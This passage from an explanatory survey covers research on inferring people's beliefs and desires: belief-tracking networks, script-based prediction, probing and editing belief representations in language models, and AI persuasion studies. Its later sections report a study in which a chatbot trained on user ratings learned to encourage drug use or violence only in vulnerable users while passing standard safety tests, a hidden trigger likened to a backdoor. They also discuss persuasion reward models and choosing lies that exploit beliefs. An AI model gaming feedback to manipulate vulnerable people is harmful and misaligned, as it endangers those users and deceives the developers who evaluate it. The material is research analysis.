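The jump from 28.5% to 34.4% seems to show that explicit beliefs improve prediction, but other results from the study count against this. The Bayesian reference did about as well, and it has no variable for beliefs at all. It infers only where the walker is going. (Doering and colleagues treat it as an approximate upper limit, because it uses nearly the same rule for choosing routes as the simulator. With the whole route visible it reached 94%, compared with 52% for the explicit model.)

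The researchers also removed each channel in turn. On the standard tests, which used familiar patterns of belief, removing the belief channel changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, while removing the desire channel made it much worse. These results suggest that the explicit model gets most of its accuracy from its estimates of what people want. However, the researchers do not report the same test for unfamiliar patterns, where beliefs might matter more.

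The explicit model's lead may also be unstable. The figures in the table are averages over three training runs. In a separate check with five runs on the standard test, the model that could ignore its own estimates was right 25.3% of the time and the explicit model 19.6%. When Doering and colleagues added patterns with up to 12 supposed closures to the training data, the two models were about equal. They conclude that the explicit model is competitive, not that it is always the best predictor.

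The explicit model was also poor at detecting false beliefs. Its F1 score was 33.3%, a measure that combines the share of false beliefs it found with the share of its detections that were correct. It classified 76% of all beliefs correctly, but always answering "open" would have been right about 86% of the time, because supposed closures were rare. These figures imply that it found a little under half of the false beliefs and that roughly three in four of its detections were false alarms. With the denser patterns of false belief, its F1 score rose to about 52%, so part of the problem was a shortage of examples.

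All these results come from walkers who choose destinations using exactly the scheme of beliefs and desires that the model assumes. Real people may not choose this way, and nobody has a list of their beliefs to train the model on.

### Changing what a walker believes or wants

Unlike the other networks, the explicit model lets researchers change an estimated belief or desire, leave everything else alone, and see what happens to the predicted destination.

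To change a desire, Doering and colleagues replaced a walker's estimated preferences with those of someone seeking a different activity. For example, they could give a student on the way to class the preferences of someone looking for food. With half the path visible, this raised the predicted probability of destinations for the new activity by about 34 percentage points when the substitute preferences covered only those destinations, and by about 15 points when they were a more realistic average of estimated preferences.

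For walks to one of the walker's three favorite places, they changed a belief by marking the actual destination as closed and the other three places of its kind as open. The predicted probability of that destination fell by an average of 1.5 points for familiar walkers and 2.4 points for new ones.

These drops were in the right direction but far too small. The correct probability after the change is zero, because people in the simulator never set off for a place they believe is closed. When the researchers averaged each walker's results so that repeated walks did not count as independent evidence, the evidence for any drop remained clear for the new walkers but was only borderline for the familiar ones.

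Doering and colleagues then ran a stricter test. They gave the simulated walker the same change of belief or desire, let the simulator choose a new destination, and checked whether it matched the edited model's top prediction. The two matched only 6% to 9% of the time after a change of belief, even though the walker had only three places of the right kind left to choose from, and 9% to 22% of the time after a change of desire. The simulator's choice was among the model's five most probable destinations in 33% to 47% of cases, which is better than chance but too inaccurate to rely on for any particular walker.

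The desire channel meets the three conditions for an explicit representation fairly well, while the belief channel meets them only weakly. Anyone can read and change the belief estimates, but they are often wrong and changing them has little effect. Someone judging by the small drops alone would conclude that these walkers hardly care whether a place is open, when they care about it more than anything else.

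### People as short programs

Much everyday behavior follows routines that an observer can predict without thinking about anyone's mind. A driver who sees someone step onto a crosswalk can predict that they will cross without knowing where they are going. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE, a system that predicts people's behavior from such routines, or scripts.

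ROTE shows a language model what an agent has done so far and asks it to write short Python programs that would behave in the same way. A program might say, for example, "move up until you hit a wall, then move down". ROTE typically generates 30 candidates and weights each program $\lambda$ by

$$P(\lambda \mid h) \propto P(\lambda) \prod_i P(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda)$$

where $h$ is the record of what the agent observed, $o_i$, and did, $a_i$. A program gives probability $1-\varepsilon$ to the action it predicts and divides $\varepsilon$ equally among the others. Suppose there are six possible actions and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. A correct prediction then contributes a factor of 0.9 and a wrong one a factor of 0.02, so a program that explains one more move than an equally plausible rival ends up with 45 times its weight. ROTE predicts the next action by a weighted vote of the programs.

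Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with behavior cloning, which trains a neural network to imitate recorded actions, and with a language model asked directly for the next action. They also included AutoToM, a belief-inference method that uses a language model to propose what an agent might believe and want, then uses inverse planning to choose among the proposals.

In the main test, the methods had to predict several moves ahead on a grid with walls and colored blocks. In one version, the agents followed ten scripts that the researchers had written. In another, ten people acted out their own interpretations of those scripts. A further test used a household simulator, where the methods had to predict only the next tool an AI agent would use while doing chores. The table gives each method's best accuracy across three language models.

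| Method | Scripted agents | People | Household agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52.2% | 32.9% | 53.7% |
| Language model asked directly | 34.0% | 17.6% | 33.3% |
| AutoToM (belief inference) | 20.2% | 15.6% | 5.0% |

ROTE also did significantly better than behavior cloning in all three settings. When a scripted agent moved to a new grid, the programs ROTE had already written predicted its behavior better than any other method did. Reusing a program also takes very little computation, whereas the other methods based on language models have to generate new text for every prediction.

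In a further study, 25 people watched the first 20 steps of a human player's run and predicted the next five moves. Overall, ROTE was about as accurate as these human predictors. It did better on repetitive tasks, such as moving in an L shape. The human predictors did much better when players were pursuing a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. They also did better on one simple routine, patrolling the grid clockwise, so goals don't explain the whole difference. Seeing three full examples beforehand gave the human predictors an advantage. But ROTE used language models with at most 16 billion parameters, far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so it might do better today.

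These results are good evidence for scripts but weak evidence against modeling beliefs. The players had been asked to act out scripts, which suits a method based on scripts. Everyone could see the whole grid, so nobody could have a false belief about where a block was, and inferring beliefs could help little. AutoToM also scored zero with two of the three language models. Random guessing among six moves would be right about 17% of the time, so a zero suggests that the method broke down with those models, rather than that modeling beliefs leads to bad predictions.

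The household test gave belief inference a better chance to help because agents could not see everything. ROTE won there too, but with loosely structured programs. Its accuracy fell when Jha and colleagues required the programs to follow a strict scheme of states and transitions. They suggest that inverse planning might suit such settings better.

They also raise the possibility that ROTE infers beliefs after all. Some philosophers have held that a belief is just a disposition to act in certain ways. If so, a program that captures someone's dispositions has captured their beliefs, but the railway's rule for Ana would then contain her beliefs too. ROTE's programs are explicit about what an agent does. One can read the line that makes an agent turn right at a wall, change it, and watch the prediction change. But one of the sample programs has states called "idle", "move" and "interact", and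 none of them represents what the agent takes to be true. To predict what the agent would do if it believed that a door was locked, someone would have to write the code for that belief and its effects.

### What explicit beliefs add

In these comparisons, explicit beliefs have added little to routine prediction. A study of cooperation found a similarly small benefit from modeling intentions. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) built an agent for the cooking game *Overcooked* that infers what its partner is trying to do and picks a matching strategy. The agent did only slightly better when it described its partner using 44 intentions, such as picking up an onion from the pile, than when it used just the game's six basic actions. It represented no beliefs in either case, and its partners were other trained agents.

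A habit model can often predict what people do without representing their beliefs, because those beliefs are usually either true or reflected in what people have just done. If Ana has turned right for lunch all week, a habit model will predict that she turns right again, whether she dislikes the café on the left or thinks it has closed. The two explanations predict different behavior only when something changes what she expects, as in the Lucas critique.

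In the lunch example, the extra structure lets the model predict how Ana would respond to new information. Suppose she faces the same choice tomorrow, with the beliefs and tastes that the observer inferred from her turn. The model gives a 67% chance that she goes to the noodle bar. That would drop to 31% if she learned that the café was open, and rise to 92% if someone convinced her that it was closed. The observer has never seen how she responds to either message. The model calculates the two new figures by setting her belief to "open" or "closed" and running the planner again.

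An inspector could use the first of these answers. If correcting a customer's mistake would more than halve the chance of a sale, the business depends heavily on the mistake, and the inspector has reason to ask who caused it. The inspector could check a chatbot that sells subscriptions in the same way, by changing "believes the trial is free" to "knows that it renews at full price" and seeing whether the model still predicts that the customer will sign up.

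The noodle bar's owner could use the second answer to choose a lie, much as the railway could with its cancellation notices. The owner would need no more information about Ana than the inspector has.

*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) demonstrates this kind of reversal in a harmless setting. It models an audience that infers animated characters' goals by inverse planning, then uses that model to choose movements that will lead viewers to a particular conclusion, for example that one character is helping another. Storytellers have always done something similar, and their audiences generally want them to. The same calculation could choose a salesperson's actions so that a customer wrongly infers good intentions.

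Doering and colleagues suggest that city planners could ask how many more people would ride the subway if they believed it was safe. They also warn that a government or company could use such a model on people's movements to predict dissent or illness. A transit agency that asked the subway question could respond by making the subway safer, or by persuading people that it is safe when it isn't.

Instead of modeling beliefs, a manipulator can often try many messages and keep the ones that work. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary found its tactics by trial and error against simulated players, and a website with millions of visitors can experiment on the visitors themselves. Modeling beliefs explicitly matters most when there is no chance to experiment, as with a message nobody has sent before or a single conversation with one important person. Inspectors are often in that position because they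 want to know whether a false message would work without sending it to anyone.

Either use depends on the model being right about how beliefs affect actions. Labeling part of a model "belief" does not ensure this, as the weak belief channel in Doering and colleagues' network shows. Doering and colleagues suggest testing such models on real people with events that change beliefs at a known time. If a railway announces at 8 a.m. that a line is closed, for example, passengers' routes before and after the announcement would show whether changing that belief in the model has the same effect as changing it in real life.

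## Belief tracking in language models

Doering and colleagues built slots for beliefs into their network and supplied the correct contents during training. Language models have no such built-in slots and are not given the correct beliefs. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of their training, they only learn to predict the next token in huge amounts of text. But people in that text often act on false beliefs, so a model could predict the text better by tracking what each person believes. Researchers have looked for this ability both in models' answers and in their internal activity.

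### The false-belief test

Researchers test language models with false-belief stories that have the same structure as the Sally-Anne test. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) includes a story about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees this happen in one version of the story but not in the other, so she should believe the pitcher contains almond milk in the first version and oat milk in the second. Researchers need both versions because a model that always names the actual contents will get the first one right without tracking what Noor believes.

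The early results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children, according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to such tasks could easily make a model fail. In one classic story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes the label. When Ullman changed the story so that the character would not be misled, for example by making the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often got the character's belief wrong. The review points out that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag, so some of these failures may have come from misunderstanding the bag rather than the character's belief.

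GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, does well on the basic false-belief test. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 assigned a probability of almost 100% to the container where the character believed the object was, and 0% to the one that actually held it. The older GPT-4o assigned the correct container only 43% in one condition and about 77% in others.

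Smaller models do much worse. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model was given stories ending with phrases such as "John believes the book is in the", and the study compared the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket". Only 14 models reliably changed their predictions according to whether John had seen someone move the book. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing. A model with ten times as many parameters was right about 8 percentage points more often.

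Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to John when the last sentence used "thinks" than when it used "looks". This bias was about as strong in people as in the models, so people could in principle have picked it up from patterns in language. But people were more sensitive to what John had seen than any model tested was, so those patterns do not seem enough to explain that sensitivity. However, the largest models in the main comparison had only about 32 billion parameters, and a larger model might learn more from the same text.

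### Stating a belief and using it

A language model can correctly identify what a character believes but fail to use that belief when predicting or judging the character's actions. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap and found that it was large in the leading models of the time. Each story in the test contains a fact that a character doesn't know. A story might say that a sealed carton of milk has gone sour and that Ana is taking it to the checkout. The questions are whether Ana knows the milk is sour, what she will do next, and whether that would be reasonable. The correct answers are that she doesn't know, that she will pay for the milk, and that paying is reasonable.

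*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found that smaller models still have this problem. Like ToMnet, Llama-3.1-8B could report a belief without basing its prediction on it. It recognized what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behavior correctly only 28.9% of the time. Random guessing between the two possible answers would have been right 50% of the time, so the model was apparently predicting as if the characters knew everything the reader knows.

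Adding a reminder of the character's mental state to the prompt closed much of the gap. The model then predicted behavior correctly 63.2% of the time, and 69.7% when the researchers also trained it briefly on an answered question from a similar story. Putting the answered question in the prompt, without a reminder or further training, raised accuracy on behavior predictions to 66.0% but lowered accuracy from 26.2% to 14.0% on whether an action was reasonable, so the example did not give the model a general ability to reason from beliefs. Stories in which beliefs change over time remained difficult. On these, Llama-3.1-8B chose the right answer from seven or eight options 19.7% of the time, and 32.6% with examples.

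Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave larger models the harder task of producing beliefs. A model might have to make Olivia believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it isn't. It could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, so it could let Olivia watch the clock go into the cupboard, send her away, and take the clock out again. In another version of each task, the model read a finished story and had to answer every question about it correctly. Their counts give these success rates on the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs:

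| Model | Answering questions about beliefs | Producing the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

GPT-5 was the only model to outperform the human participants, all of whom had first passed two simple tasks of the same kind. But on 31% of the tasks, it succeeded in one format and failed in the other, though some of these differences may be due to chance. Its success rate also varied more than people's between settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception, although the setting should have made no difference. This is a milder form of the brittleness that Ullman found. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these models and may do better.

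### Probing and editing beliefs

A language model can answer correctly by tracking beliefs or by following a rule about who was in the room, much as the chimpanzees could have followed a rule about their rivals' lines of sight. Researchers have looked inside the models to find out which they do. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list over dozens of layers. In each layer, units called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

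Zhu and colleagues studied the attention heads of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. They gave the model each story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They then trained probes to predict, from one head's activity, whether the statement was true and whether the story's character believed it. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not predict the character's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy.

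They then edited the most informative heads while the model answered questions, replacing each head's output $x$ with

$$x + \alpha \sigma \theta$$

where $\theta$ is a direction found by a probe, $\sigma$ is how much the activity normally varies in that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Pushing in random directions did almost nothing, and neither did pushing toward "Noor believes this". The most effective direction combined two things: "Noor believes this, and it is false". The table shows how it changed accuracy on questions about beliefs in Mistral-7B and a similar model, DeepSeek-7B.

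| | Character saw the change | Character missed the change | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before editing | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, after editing | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, before editing | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, after editing | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The edit helped Mistral-7B distinguish the two versions of a story. The share of stories for which DeepSeek-7B got both versions right hardly changed, so the edit seems mainly to have made that model more likely to say a character was mistaken, whether or not the character was.

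These directions meet the first condition for an explicit representation, since a probe can read them, but not the second. Every edit that had much effect also changed the model's encoding of the facts, so nobody changed Noor's belief on its own. Editing Mistral-7B doubled its accuracy on what mistaken characters believed, but raised its accuracy on what they would do next only from 30% to 41%.

### The lookback mechanism

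Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how a model gets from a story to an answer. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model finds the answer in four steps:

1. It labels everything by order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and beer is the first drink and coffee the second.
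2. It copies the labels for the character and the object to the drink. The activity at the word "coffee" now encodes "second character, second object, second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their labels to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads there look back for a drink with matching labels and retrieve the label "second drink".
4. It uses "second drink" to look back again, and this time retrieves the word "coffee".

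Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. It works much like finding a library book, where a reader uses the author and title to find the shelf number, then uses that number to find the book.

They confirmed the last two steps by copying activity from one story into another. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the correct answer is the first drink. When they copied the last token's activity from layers after 56, the model's answer to the original question changed from "coffee" to "tea". When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. In those layers the model had retrieved only the label "first drink", and in the original story the first drink is beer. The change to "beer" would be hard to explain if the model carried the name of the drink forward from the start. The effect was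 consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

So far the model has only recorded who filled what. When asked what Bob believes the cup contains, it answers "unknown", as instructed, because nothing in the story indicates that Bob was watching. If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model answers "coffee". It marks the sentence about who can see whom, and at later tokens it uses that mark to retrieve information about the character Bob was watching, probably Carla's order label. In layers 10 to 23, copying the activity at this sentence from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he couldn't was enough to change the answer from "unknown" to "coffee".

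The lookback mechanism meets the three conditions better than the directions that Zhu and colleagues found. Prakash and colleagues located the labels, redirected one without changing the drinks, and correctly predicted the new answer, including the unexpected "beer". But the same labels would be just as useful for remembering who did what, which doesn't require representing anyone's mind. The visibility edit comes closer to changing a belief, because it changes what Bob knows but not what is in the cup. Even then, the model is only answering a question about Bob, and the experiments did not test whether the edit would change a prediction about which drink he will reach for.

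### Keeping beliefs apart from facts

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked how models avoid confusing what someone believes with what is true. They used sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, they found that one small part of the activity, which they call the value slot, holds a color. Another part, at the end of the question, determines whether the model answers with Anna's belief or with the truth. They call this part the router.

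Researchers found the value slot by searching for the part of the model's activity that changed its answer about Anna's belief when they replaced it with the same part from another story. The replacement worked about 90% as well on questions about the real color, so the slot does not mark its contents as a belief. The slot works the same way whether a story states a belief or only implies it. In stories where an observer sees one of two people paint a cup, changing which painter she saw changed the model's answer about her belief in 99% of cases.

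The researchers tested the router by copying its activity from a sentence about a different object in a third color. The model switched from giving the cup's real color to giving the color Anna believed it was, and never gave the third color. The copied activity therefore changed whose view the model reported without transferring a color. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the router for beliefs lowered accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made almost no difference.

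Probes alone would have been misleading here. A probe could classify with perfect accuracy, from the activity at the color word, whether the sentence described a belief or reality. But changing the value slot at that word had no effect on whether the model's output gave the belief or the reality.

The router meets all three conditions, but it represents only whether a question concerns a belief or reality, which is less than a model of Anna's mind. It is also not specific to beliefs. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele and colleagues found that models use much the same mechanism to keep reality apart from fiction, the past and hypothetical situations. Removing it to stop a model from tracking beliefs would probably also damage the model's ability to follow a novel or answer a "what if" question.

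The experiments used a small set of sentences about colors and materials, and did not test whether the model could predict what Anna would do. Steele and colleagues could test GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 only by asking them questions, because editing a model requires access to its parameters, which the developers do not release. Prakash and colleagues found similar mechanisms in Llama-3.1-405B, the largest model they edited. Only the companies that own the strongest models of 2026 could provide evidence from inside them.

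Many of the models in these studies were trained to follow instructions after pretraining, but this further training does not seem to be necessary for tracking beliefs. Steele and colleagues found the value slot and the router in models that had only been pretrained. *Mechanist* (2026) followed Pythia-1B, a small model, through pretraining and identified attention heads that help it distinguish facts from people's beliefs. The effect of switching these heads off changed along with the model's ability to make these distinctions. Predicting text was therefore enough to produce at least a simple form of belief tracking.

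### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, Centaur, to predict what people will do in psychology experiments. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of millions of participants' choices in such experiments, written out in words. *Nature* published the work in July 2025.

Each record contains the experiment's instructions, followed by what one participant saw and did. For a task like the game with two squares, it might describe a participant choosing the left square and winning nothing, then choosing the right square and winning. Brackets mark the choices. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* that only errors on the bracketed text count during this training. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their first network for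 the same purpose, but they had to fit it to one game at a time, whereas Centaur can take a description of any task as input.

Centaur predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments, according to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a paper critical of the model. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Binz and colleagues consider Centaur a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. They cite its accuracy and its internal activity, which appeared to become more closely aligned with human behavior during training.

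Critics doubted that Centaur understood the tasks. It had predicted choices well in an earlier test with key information removed, but it might have inferred the missing information from what remained. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) therefore removed the task information completely in some tests and replaced the instructions with misleading ones, such as "Please choose option A", in others. Centaur could still predict choices well, so they concluded that it has a fundamental limitation in understanding instructions. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Ding compared it to an overprepared student. Such a student can learn tricks for guessing the answers without understanding the material, and an exam on which those tricks work will not reveal this.

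The misleading instruction is a limited test because the prompt still contained the record of the participant's behavior. Someone who has chosen option B several times has evidently not followed an instruction to choose A, so a good predictor should give more weight to the record than to the instruction. Removing the instructions is more informative because it shows how much of people's behavior Centaur can predict from their earlier choices alone.

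*Not Even Wrong* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons, calling Centaur a step toward a model of behavior "sans cognition". Centaur does not specify a mechanism for how people think, and the same training could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that did not come from people.

Centaur is a behavior model, judged by its inputs and outputs. But it is built on a close relative of the models in which Prakash and colleagues found lookbacks, and training on choices probably left much of that mechanism in place. Centaur may therefore contain a partial mental-state model that it rarely uses to predict choices. Researchers could test this by taking an experiment that misleads participants about the odds, editing Centaur's encoding of what a participant believes, and checking whether the predicted choice changes to match.

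### What accuracy leaves open

In a study by Zhu, Xie and colleagues, two different methods predicted people's choices equally well. The researchers trained the same small language model in several ways to predict what percentage of people would choose each of two gambles. One version, trained in Centaur's style, gave the percentages immediately. Another first wrote out reasoning about the average payoff of each gamble, people's attitudes to risk and common biases. On 1,462 new problems, both versions had a typical error of about 12 percentage points, and the difference was not significant.

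Both versions predict a total over many people, as a population model does, but one also writes about how people think. The accuracy of their predictions could not have distinguished them. The written reasoning is not conclusive either, because a model can write a plausible account of people's motives but reach its prediction another way. Llama-3.1-8B was almost perfectly accurate about what characters knew but mostly failed to use that information.

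The training task is also a poor guide to whether a system models beliefs. Pythia-1B was trained only to predict text, yet it came to distinguish beliefs from facts. A company that fine-tunes a language model to predict clicks might truthfully say that it trained the system only on behavior, but the system could still have inherited a way of representing what customers believe. An inspector would need to test the predictions the company uses. If editing the model's encoding of a customer's belief changes its answers about the customer but not its click predictions, the system contains a model of beliefs, but its click predictions don't depend on it.

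## What a model of the individual adds to persuasion and deception

A chatbot that can work out what someone believes might be better at changing their mind. Researchers usually test this by giving a chatbot information about some of the people it talks to but not others, then comparing how much each group's opinions change. They have mostly not looked at the model's internal activity.

### Two experiments with personal data

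Salvi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, found a large benefit. They held 150 debates in each of four conditions, with 820 people in all. Participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and the opponent either had personal information about them or did not.

When GPT-4 had participants' personal information, their odds of ending up in greater agreement with their opponent were 81.7% higher than against a human. Without the information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. If a participant had an even chance of reaching a certain level of agreement with a human opponent, the chance would be about 65% against GPT-4 with the information and 55% without it. Human opponents who had the same information were not measurably more persuasive.

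*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on AI persuasion, takes this to suggest that personalization was crucial to GPT-4's performance, which is probably too strong. With so few debates, a non-significant 21.3% is compatible with both no advantage over people and a large one. Dividing one estimate by the other suggests that personal information raised GPT-4's own odds by about 50%, but the true figure could be much lower or higher.

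A far larger study found only a slight benefit. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation in which the model argued for it. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. On average, a conversation moved people by 9.4 points. The table shows how much various changes added.

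| Change | Extra movement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | 1.59 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Persuasion reward model, open-weight models | 2.32 |
| Persuasion reward model, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Personal information | 0.43 |

The persuasion reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This made Llama-3.1-8B, which can run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

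Hackenburg and colleagues supplied personal information in three ways. They put a participant's first rating and the reasons for it into the prompt. They fine-tuned models on conversations that came with this information and nine more items, such as age, gender and party. They also trained a reward model that used all of it. None of these methods added more than one point.

The two studies are hard to compare because Salvi and colleagues used one older model in debates and measured the odds of agreement, while Hackenburg and colleagues averaged over several models in looser conversations and measured points on a scale. Personal information may also help less when a model is already persuasive without it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that found mixed results on personalization, mentions this as a possible explanation for why an earlier experiment found no consistent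 benefit from matching messages to people's party. A small study that finds a significant effect is also more likely than a large one to overstate it. The estimate of 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) is the better guide for ordinary conversations about politics.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI can now out-persuade even experts in writing. This does not show that a model benefits from knowing its target. Hackenburg and colleagues had already given a simpler reason to expect the result, which is that a language model can produce large amounts of relevant information almost instantly.

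### When it helps to know the person

How much a persuader gains from knowing someone depends on whether different people need different messages. Let $u(m,z)$ be the number of points by which message $m$ moves a person with characteristics $z$. A persuader who knows $z$ can pick the best message for each person. One who does not know it has to pick the message with the best average. The benefit of knowing is

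$$V = E_z\big[\max_m u(m,z)\big] - \max_m E_z\big[u(m,z)\big]$$

where $E_z$ is the average over people. $V$ cannot be negative, because an ideal persuader can always ignore the information. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* makes a similar point, and argues that researchers should ask which kinds of personalization help most, and by how much, rather than whether personalization can help at all.

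Suppose a railway wants residents to support a new line. A message about fares moves half of them by 10 points and the other half by 8. A message about safety moves the first half by 8 points and the second by 10. Either message moves residents by 9 points on average, and matching messages to people raises this to 10, so $V$ is 1. Suppose the railway also has a detailed message about journey times that moves everyone by 10 points. Residents still differ in what they care about, but $V$ falls to zero because sending everyone this message works as well as matching messages to people.

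The UK results look more like the second case. The most effective of eight prompts told the model to provide facts and evidence, and each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points of movement. Two other prompts, which relied more on engaging with the individual, did worse than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. One called for moral reframing, or arguing from the listener's own values, and the other for deep canvassing, or drawing out the listener's experiences.

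However, these comparisons measure only part of what a model of the individual contributes, namely the added benefit of having personal information before the conversation starts. Chatbots without that information could still read what participants wrote, over an average of seven turns. Someone who objects to a new railway because of the noise will often say so, and the chatbot can then respond to that objection. The reward model also read the conversation so far before scoring each reply.

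Conversation made a much larger difference. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than when participants only read a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Some of this may come from the model adapting to the person, and some from the participant spending longer on the subject and seeing more facts. Researchers could separate the two by showing some participants the transcript of a conversation with somebody else, where the model's replies present just as many facts but address another person's objections.

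An average can also hide large effects on a few people. The 0.43 points could mean that personal information makes a chatbot slightly more persuasive to everyone, or that it moves 2% of people by an extra 21.5 points and makes no difference to the rest. The second possibility would be much worse for someone worried about manipulation.

### A chatbot that singles out vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced an extreme version of that second case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of data that OpenAI later partly blamed for GPT-4o's sycophancy. Other language models simulated the users. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

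In one set of conversations, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs or commit violence. Most of these users gave good ratings to sound advice. The rest, whom the researchers called "gameable", gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. Each conversation began with background on the user, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist and that the others were independent.

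Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening when Williams and colleagues reduced that share further.

A simplified calculation shows why training produces this strategy. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and approve only of encouragement, while the rest approve only of sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets a thumbs-up 98% of the time, one that encourages everyone gets it 2% of the time, and one that can tell the two groups apart gets it every time. $V$ is therefore only two percentage points, but to gain them the chatbot has to reverse its advice to the people most likely to follow it.

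Ordinary tests would probably miss the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which do not contain the cues that trigger the bad behavior. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker builds into a model, except that here nobody intended to build one.

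The chatbot needed only a behavior model to do this. It had to learn that a certain kind of background goes with a thumbs-up for encouragement, and nothing in the training required it to represent what the user believed or why the user was vulnerable. The results held even when the background did not describe gameable users as gullible, so any reliable difference between the two groups seems to have been enough. The chatbot may have represented much more, since language models can track beliefs, but its behavior does not show that it did.

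A model does need information about the individual, though, which is another reason user ratings are riskier than paid ratings. When developers train on paid ratings, the model usually has no information about the person who will rate a particular answer, so it can exploit only the mistakes that raters share, such as favoring confident detail. A user who rates a conversation has usually just written half of it, which gives the model information about that user, and a chatbot with a memory of past conversations has even more.

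The experiment shows what training does when such users exist, but not how many there are or how they would behave. The researchers wrote the rule that determined gameable users' ratings, and they did not try the training on real people, partly for ethical reasons. Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, object that simulated users lack the changing beliefs, emotions and sense of consequences that make real people more or less easy to influence, so they studied financial and emotional decisions with 233 human participants. A real user might start to doubt a therapist chatbot that recommends drugs, or feel worse the next day and rate it lower. But the basic mechanism requires only a small group of people who reward bad advice in the short run and can be recognized from what they write.

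Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. That could make developers more confident in a model that was about as harmful as before. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings but had an unwelcome effect in a task that involved lying.

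### Saying something false and aiming at a false belief

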